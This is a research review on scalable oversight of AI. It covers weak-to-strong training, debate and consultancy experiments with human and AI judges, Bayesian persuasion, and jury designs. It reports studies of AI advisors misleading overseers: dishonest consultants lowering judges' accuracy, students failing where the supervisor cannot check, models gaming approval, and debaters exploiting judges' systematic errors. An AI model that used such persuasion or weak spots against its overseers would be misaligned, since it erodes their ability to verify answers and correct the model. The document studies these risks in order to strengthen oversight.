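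Some features are more salient to models than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave models a right and a wrong solution to each mathematics problem. They altered one of the two, chosen at random, by adding extra punctuation, changing the tense or saying that a character agreed with it. The methods they tested used either no labels or labels only from an easier task. Performance fell most for the most noticeable features, and no method was reliable. On political statements, most methods sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.

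In that experiment, the distracting features were unrelated to the right answer, and no human labels rewarded the model for following them. Labels from persuaded overseers would add such a reward. The closest work on weak-to-strong training is *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), which examines supervisors and data biased by misleading cues, such as the background of a photograph. That bias comes from unbalanced data rather than from anyone persuading the supervisor.

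Even a student that copies its overseer's mistakes may keep the knowledge needed to correct them. Burns and colleagues used true labels to train simple classifiers on the internal features of large models. The classifiers averaged 72% accuracy on the original models' features and 78% after the models had been trained on weak labels. Models fully trained on true labels reached 82%. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to extract from the models' features, although extracting them still required true labels.

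### Students that fail where the supervisor cannot see

The experiment by Yang and colleagues, cited earlier as an example of uneven behavior, was an early attempt to measure a different danger, in which a student's mistakes concentrate where its supervisor lacks knowledge. In the first part, small GPT-2 models taught larger GPT-2 and OPT models to recognize which of two replies was less harmful. The researchers then added a conflicting goal, either by rewarding the student for choosing the more harmful reply or by also training it on examples of helpfulness, which can conflict with avoiding harm.

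The researchers looked at the questions that a student answered correctly without the conflict and incorrectly with it. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave that answer at least 75% confidence after training on true labels. Their "deception score" is the percentage of these new mistakes that were on questions the strong model knew and the weak one did not. If the conflict caused 200 mistakes and 60 were on such questions, the score would be 30%.

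Such mistakes appeared in almost all of the experiments, and the score rose as the gap between the models grew. Part of that rise may occur simply because a wider gap leaves more questions that only the strong model can answer. The score alone is not enough to distinguish this effect from a specific tendency of the student to fail where its supervisor cannot answer. Training through a model of intermediate size reduced the problem somewhat.

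No student argued with its supervisor, despite the word "deception". The mistakes came from the second goal, so they don't show whether labels from persuaded overseers are easier to learn than other labels. Live approval could act as such a second goal if a student trained on both live approval and fixed labels.

No published experiment seems to have compared students trained on errors caused by persuasion with students trained on ordinary errors, which would settle the question. The nearest case is the 2024 study of models that learned to mislead evaluators. One of its graders was trained on the verdicts of people who had read arguments for right and wrong answers. Some of those verdicts were wrong, but the researchers did not test which of the mistakes the grader had learned.

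The debate studies have already collected verdicts on questions with known answers, so a first test would not need new participants. Researchers could train one student on the original verdicts and another on a copy with the same number of mistakes assigned to random questions. If the first student did worse, the cause would be the pattern of the judges' mistakes, although that pattern could come from hard questions as well as from persuasion.

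## When being open to argument makes an overseer better

Arguments also correct overseers, which counts against the last premise of the argument, that nothing else about live oversight makes up for the wrong verdicts persuasion causes. In the quiz experiment, people did better than those working alone when Claude argued for the right answer, and one model judge caught a faulty program only after a critic had named the flaw. Whether such corrections outweigh the damage depends largely on how well overseers understand their advisor.

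### A judge who knows the advisor's strategy

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow asked how far an advisor can sway a judge who reasons perfectly and knows that the advisor wants only a favorable verdict. The advisor decides in advance what evidence will appear in each kind of case and must stick to that plan. The judge knows the plan, sees the evidence, works out the probabilities, then decides. Their example was a prosecutor who wants convictions in a court where 30% of defendants are guilty. The same numbers can be applied to an AI model's answers.

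Suppose 30 of a model's 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts an answer if it seems at least 50% likely to be right. If the judge ignores all the model's arguments for its answers, each one seems only 30% likely to be right, so the judge rejects all 100, including the 30 that are right.

Now suppose the model can make either a strong case or a weak one for each answer. It makes a strong case for all 30 right answers and for $x$ of the 70 wrong ones. When the judge sees a strong case, the probability that the answer is right is

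$$\frac{30}{30+x}.$$

This is at least 50% as long as $x$ is at most 30. The model's best plan is therefore to make a strong case for exactly 30 wrong answers and a weak case for the other 40. The judge then accepts 60 answers, half of them wrong, despite knowing the model's plan.

A credulous judge takes every strong case as proof, so the model makes a strong case for all 100 answers and the judge accepts them all.

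| Judge | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the model | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Knows the model's strategy | 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Credulous | 100 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

The judge who knows the model's strategy can't be less accurate than the one who ignores the model, because ignoring it is always an option. The credulous judge's 40 extra errors come entirely from misjudging the model. A smaller misjudgment does less harm. If the judge expects the model to make strong cases for 30 of the wrong answers and it makes them for 50, the judge still accepts every strong case and is wrong 50 times.

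However, all of the knowing judge's errors are false acceptances, which do the most harm in training. The 50% threshold suits a judge who thinks both kinds of error are equally bad. A judge who thinks a false acceptance is three times as bad as a false rejection should accept an answer only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. To keep its strong cases convincing, the model can then make them for only 10 wrong answers, since $30/(30+10)$ is 75%, and the judge makes 10 errors instead of 30. So a demanding judge can get better information from a self-interested advisor, if the advisor adapts to the higher standard.

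A frozen labeler is in the same position as the judge who ignores the model. A live overseer could be in either of the other positions, and training can push them toward the worse one. Reinforcement learning rewards the model each time the overseer accepts a wrong answer, so $x$ tends to rise, and what the overseer has learned about the model goes out of date. To keep up, the overseer needs a steady supply of answers that someone has checked for correctness. This kind of feedback protected students from an unreliable AI assistant.

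### Verdicts before and after a debate

Most of the debate studies with people could not distinguish judges who were corrected by arguments from those who were misled by them. But Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded each judge's verdict before and after the debate. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific subjects that most people know little about, such as exascale computers and mirror-image molecules. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States held back an existing market by banning such flights, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable.

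The study used verdicts from 507 people in five experiments. Each person first said which of two broader claims they believed, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. Roughly half held the mistaken view. Everyone then chose between the two specific statements, gave their confidence, read three rounds of argument and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters or the lone consultant. Participants had agreed not to look anything up.

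| Experiment | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 | 19 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 | 16 |

Comparing only the two accuracy figures hides the harm from consultancy. Of the 80 people, 34 changed their answer, but the changes canceled out. Average confidence also rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than it did after debates, although accuracy did not improve.

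The improvement after debates was statistically significant ($p = 0.028$), but 57.6% is not a high score on questions with two options. The debate group started about ten points below the consultancy group, and the gap between their final scores is small enough to be chance. Repeated guessing, which tends to move scores back toward 50%, is a poor fit for the pattern of changes. If the 23 people who switched had done so at random, about nine or ten of them would have abandoned a right answer, but only four did.

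Most of the correction happened among people who began with the mistaken general view. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, compared with a rise from 62% to 70% among people who began with the correct view. The groups are too small for either change to be significant on its own. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58% of the time, compared with 51% on the question they had answered beforehand, so it remains unproven that reading a debate helps people answer related questions.

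AI judges did not benefit in the same way. When judges answered from their own knowledge, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. It barely changed the accuracy of most of the other large models. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the change narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The models' training data probably included many of the facts, so debate gave them little new information and could still make them less accurate.

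The same explanation fits much of the earlier evidence. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that debate tends to look good when debaters can bring out evidence the judge cannot see, and that effects are small or absent when the judge can see everything. The explanation would also account for why the extra rounds in the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues helped a weakened judge more. A frozen labeler has little to gain from contact with the student if it can already label correctly, but could gain a lot if its labels would otherwise be guesses.

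### Judges with opinions of their own

Judges had no opinions on the story questions used in earlier debate studies. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were skeptical of it, and asked them to judge specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued the cases with references, over three rounds in which the judge could ask questions.

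Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies. The skeptics gained as much from debate as the others did. But they had started out almost as accurate (62% against 64%), so their general opinions had not misled them much about these particular claims. The study is therefore a weaker test of whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs than it appears.

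It is more informative about consultancy, because the researchers report how judges fared with honest and dishonest consultants. Combining their figures gives this:

| What the consultant argued for | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| A falsehood | 230 | 61% | 37% |

Honest consultants helped judges about as much as dishonest ones hurt them, so the net effect was close to zero. As in the quiz experiment, the effect depends on how often the advisor is right. If judges react as they did here, consultancy raises their accuracy once the consultant argues for the truth in about 52% of cases, compared with 55% in the quiz. At about 70%, judges would be as accurate as they were after debates, and at 80%, they would be right about 75% of the time. So a lone advisor who is usually right may well help an overseer more than a staged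 debate in which one side is always wrong.

An overseer in that position would still accept about 63% of the falsehoods put to them, up from 39% before hearing the case, and that share could rise as they came to trust the advisor more.

Prior opinions did matter in one respect. When judges had started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the skeptics kept their answer 61% of the time, compared with 40% for those who accepted the consensus. Perhaps people who distrust official experts also distrust an AI that cites them, and this protected the skeptics here. They still accepted correction about as often as the others did, in 72% of the sessions where they were wrong and the consultant was right. The numbers are small, but this suggests that people can resist false arguments and still be open to correct ones.

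### Evidence without the advisor's verdict

Overseers might get the benefits of contact with a model at less risk if they saw the evidence it found but not its conclusions. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind by having people rate 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini models as accurate or inaccurate. An AI system that searched the web and then rated each sentence was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of several.

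The AI was much worse on the 280 sentences it was least sure about. It was right on 60.5% of them, and the human majority was right on 71.3%. The researchers therefore used the AI's rating where it was confident and people's ratings elsewhere, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

The human raters then received ten different amounts of help from the AI on these hard sentences. When they saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. When they saw only search results and quoted passages, they did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. This matches the reading experiments in which quotations helped judges but the accompanying arguments did not.

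As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and help that pushed them toward a verdict became harmful. A company that tested an assistant on new raters would therefore overestimate its value for experienced ones.

Showing overseers evidence without a verdict keeps them from leaning on the advisor's judgment. It doesn't protect them from a slanted selection, so this fix depends on who selects the evidence. The assistant was a separate system that nobody had trained to win approval for the sentences under review. A model that chose passages to support its own work could leave out the decisive one, and missing evidence was the most common cause of error in the consultancies with people.

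### Advisors who settle the question between themselves

Another idea is to spare the overseer the argument altogether. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two strong models discuss expert-level questions they had answered differently. Each model looked for the point that caused the disagreement, rather than defending its answer to the end, and then either kept its answer or adopted the other's. The discussion stopped when they agreed or after five turns, and a weaker model gave the verdict.

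With this method the judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after debates and about 20% when they answered alone. The researchers kept only questions on which exactly one of the two models was right, so choosing between the two answers at random would have scored 50%. The judges clearly beat that score after the discussions but not after the debates.

The judges had little effect on the result. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judges adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. In effect, the method replaces the overseer's judgment with the models'. The stronger model in each pair had answered 64.6% of these questions correctly on its own, so a judge who knew which model was stronger and copied those answers would have done slightly better than the discussions did.

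Advisors can also persuade each other of wrong answers. On the hardest set of questions, discussion often led GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to settle on the wrong answer, which judges then approved. These judges were right only about 38% of the time, compared with about 57% for judges who read separate cases from the same two models, with no discussion.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisors follow instructions and reason honestly, and they say that neither debate nor their own method is safe if a model is fundamentally dishonest. In the economists' model, a judge who accepts nearly every answer the advisors agree on is credulous, which works well as long as the advisors are trustworthy. With a stronger judge, their method lost its advantage over debate, perhaps because such a judge could learn something from the debaters' disagreement.

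### Errors that a debater can steer toward

All of these methods leave the overseer with some systematic errors. Asking a person the same question several times removes most random errors, but a fixed misconception produces the same wrong answer every time. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* traces systematic human error to limited attention, cognitive biases, faulty reasoning and moral blind spots, among other causes. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, includes biased judgment and a lack of the expertise needed to verify answers among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

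In theoretical work on debate, the human is an oracle $H$ that the debate can consult on a question $x$ and that answers with some randomness. Suppose $H$ is systematically wrong on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of questions, and nobody knows which ones. A debate could allow for this by letting the critic replace the human's answers on up to a share $\varepsilon$ of all questions, picked out by a rule that the critic fixes before the debate begins. The defender then wins only with an argument that holds up even if the human is wrong on the questions where errors do the most damage. Some true conclusions will fail too, because they rest on a few judgments that the critic can overrule.

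This repair assumes that the error rate is measured on the right questions. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet. After long training, two debaters may ask very unusual questions, most of which could fall within that 1%. An overseer who is 99% accurate on ordinary questions could then be wrong almost every time the debate depends on their answer. Measuring the error rate on the questions trained debaters ask would solve this, but it requires knowing the right answers. One fallback is to raise $\varepsilon$ until debates stop producing useful conclusions and then lower it a little, but the resulting margin isn't based on how often people are wrong.

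A frozen labeler and a live overseer differ in the same way. Researchers measure a frozen labeler's accuracy on questions the student had no part in choosing, whereas a model that trains against a live overseer can steer toward the material where the overseer is weakest.

### Juries

If different people have different weak spots, several judges might catch what one would miss. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, for the argument that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries may reduce the risk. The case for juries goes back to a theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If each of three judges is right with probability $p$ and they err independently, their majority is right with probability

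$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

This is 65% at $p = 0.6$ and 35% at $p = 0.4$. With seven judges, it would be 71% and 29%. A jury is therefore fooled less often than a single judge by an argument that fools a minority of people, and more often by one that fools most people. The same 50% threshold decided whether a student would learn the errors in the previous section's example, so juries help least in the cases where a student would do the most harm.

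Independence is the harder condition to meet. If the errors of $K$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, and each judge errs at rate $\varepsilon$, then *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of the panel's error as proportional to

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K}\,\big[1 + (K-1)\rho\big].$$

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, seven judges reduce the variance only as much as 1.75 independent judges would, and no number of judges can reduce it more than two independent judges would. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten three-model panels was right 89.61% of the time and the best single model 89.55%, because the top models made mostly the same mistakes. Judges who all read the same persuasive argument share a source of error even if they have nothing else in common.

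The human evidence is encouraging but limited. After their experiments, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 45.8% of the time before and 65.3% after. But individuals in the debate and discussion experiments were already right about 61% of the time after reading, so most of the gain came from reading the debates rather than from combining votes. Letting groups talk for up to ten minutes did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

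Weighting votes by confidence works only if confident people are more likely to be right, as they were after debates. Keeping only verdicts with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy to 75%, though it discarded nearly three-quarters of the verdicts. After consultancies, people averaged 73% confidence but were right less than half the time, so the same weighting could have favored those the consultant had misled.

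In panels of AI judges, wrong positions sometimes had an advantage. Carro and colleagues built panels of three or seven judges and instructed each one to start from either the true or the false general belief. The judges read a debate, discussed it and voted again. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was alone or outnumbered in holding the right answer gave it up more often than an outnumbered judge with a wrong answer corrected it:

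| Panel | Outnumbered judges who gave up a right answer | Outnumbered judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Judges with the right answer were more confident than those with a wrong one, yet they gave it up more readily. This could mean that wrong positions were more persuasive, or that the models were less likely to abandon the false beliefs they had been told to adopt. The effect reversed in varied panels, where discussion raised the accuracy of seven judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those panels mixed different models and gave each judge a different invented background, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. Requiring identical judges to reach a consensus was the worst option and lowered accuracy from 49.0%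 to 44.0%.

A developer who wants a jury would therefore do better to collect separate votes from different kinds of people than to have them talk until they agree. None of these experiments trained a model on a jury's verdicts, so AISI lists pooling raters, weighting them by confidence and letting them deliberate as open questions for training.

### Which way the published results are biased

Leaving live oversight out of weak-to-strong experiments makes their results too optimistic in some conditions and too pessimistic in others. The table gives the likely direction for the student's accuracy, on the assumption that better verdicts make a better student:

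| How people would oversee the model | Effect on the overseer's accuracy | Results from frozen labelers are probably |
|---|---|---|
| They read one model's case, and the model is wrong about half the time or more | Little change or a fall | About right or too optimistic |
| They read one model's case, and the model is usually right | A rise, with more wrong answers accepted | Too pessimistic about accuracy, too optimistic about false acceptances |
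| They reward a model for approval and seldom learn which answers were right | A fall as training goes on | Too optimistic, increasingly so |
| They hear both sides on a question they know little about | A rise | Too pessimistic |
| They hear both sides on a question they could already answer | Mixed, with some falls among AI judges | Uncertain |
| They see evidence from a separate assistant, without its verdict | A rise that fades with practice | Too pessimistic for new raters |

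Plain RLHF on hard tasks fits the third row best, because raters see one model's work, the model trains on their approval, and answer keys are scarce. The argument holds there, and the premise that nothing offsets persuasion is close to true. The argument fails when somebody has a reason to point out the flaws, or when overseers regularly learn how reliable the model has been.

Better verdicts may not make a better student, because a debate might reduce the number of errors but leave mainly those that fooled nearly everyone, which a student learns most easily. PGR can also fall while accuracy rises. If contact raises a supervisor's accuracy from 70% to 76% and the student's from 80% to 82%, with a ceiling of 90%, PGR drops from 0.5 to 0.43.

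The human studies may also exaggerate the value of contact, because their comparisons did not hold time constant. Sessions in the COVID-19 study lasted about 11 minutes each, and judges' verdicts improved relative to the ones they had given beforehand. Nobody measured how accurate the same people would have been after 11 minutes alone with a search engine, or how much a student would gain from the many quick labels the judges could have written instead.
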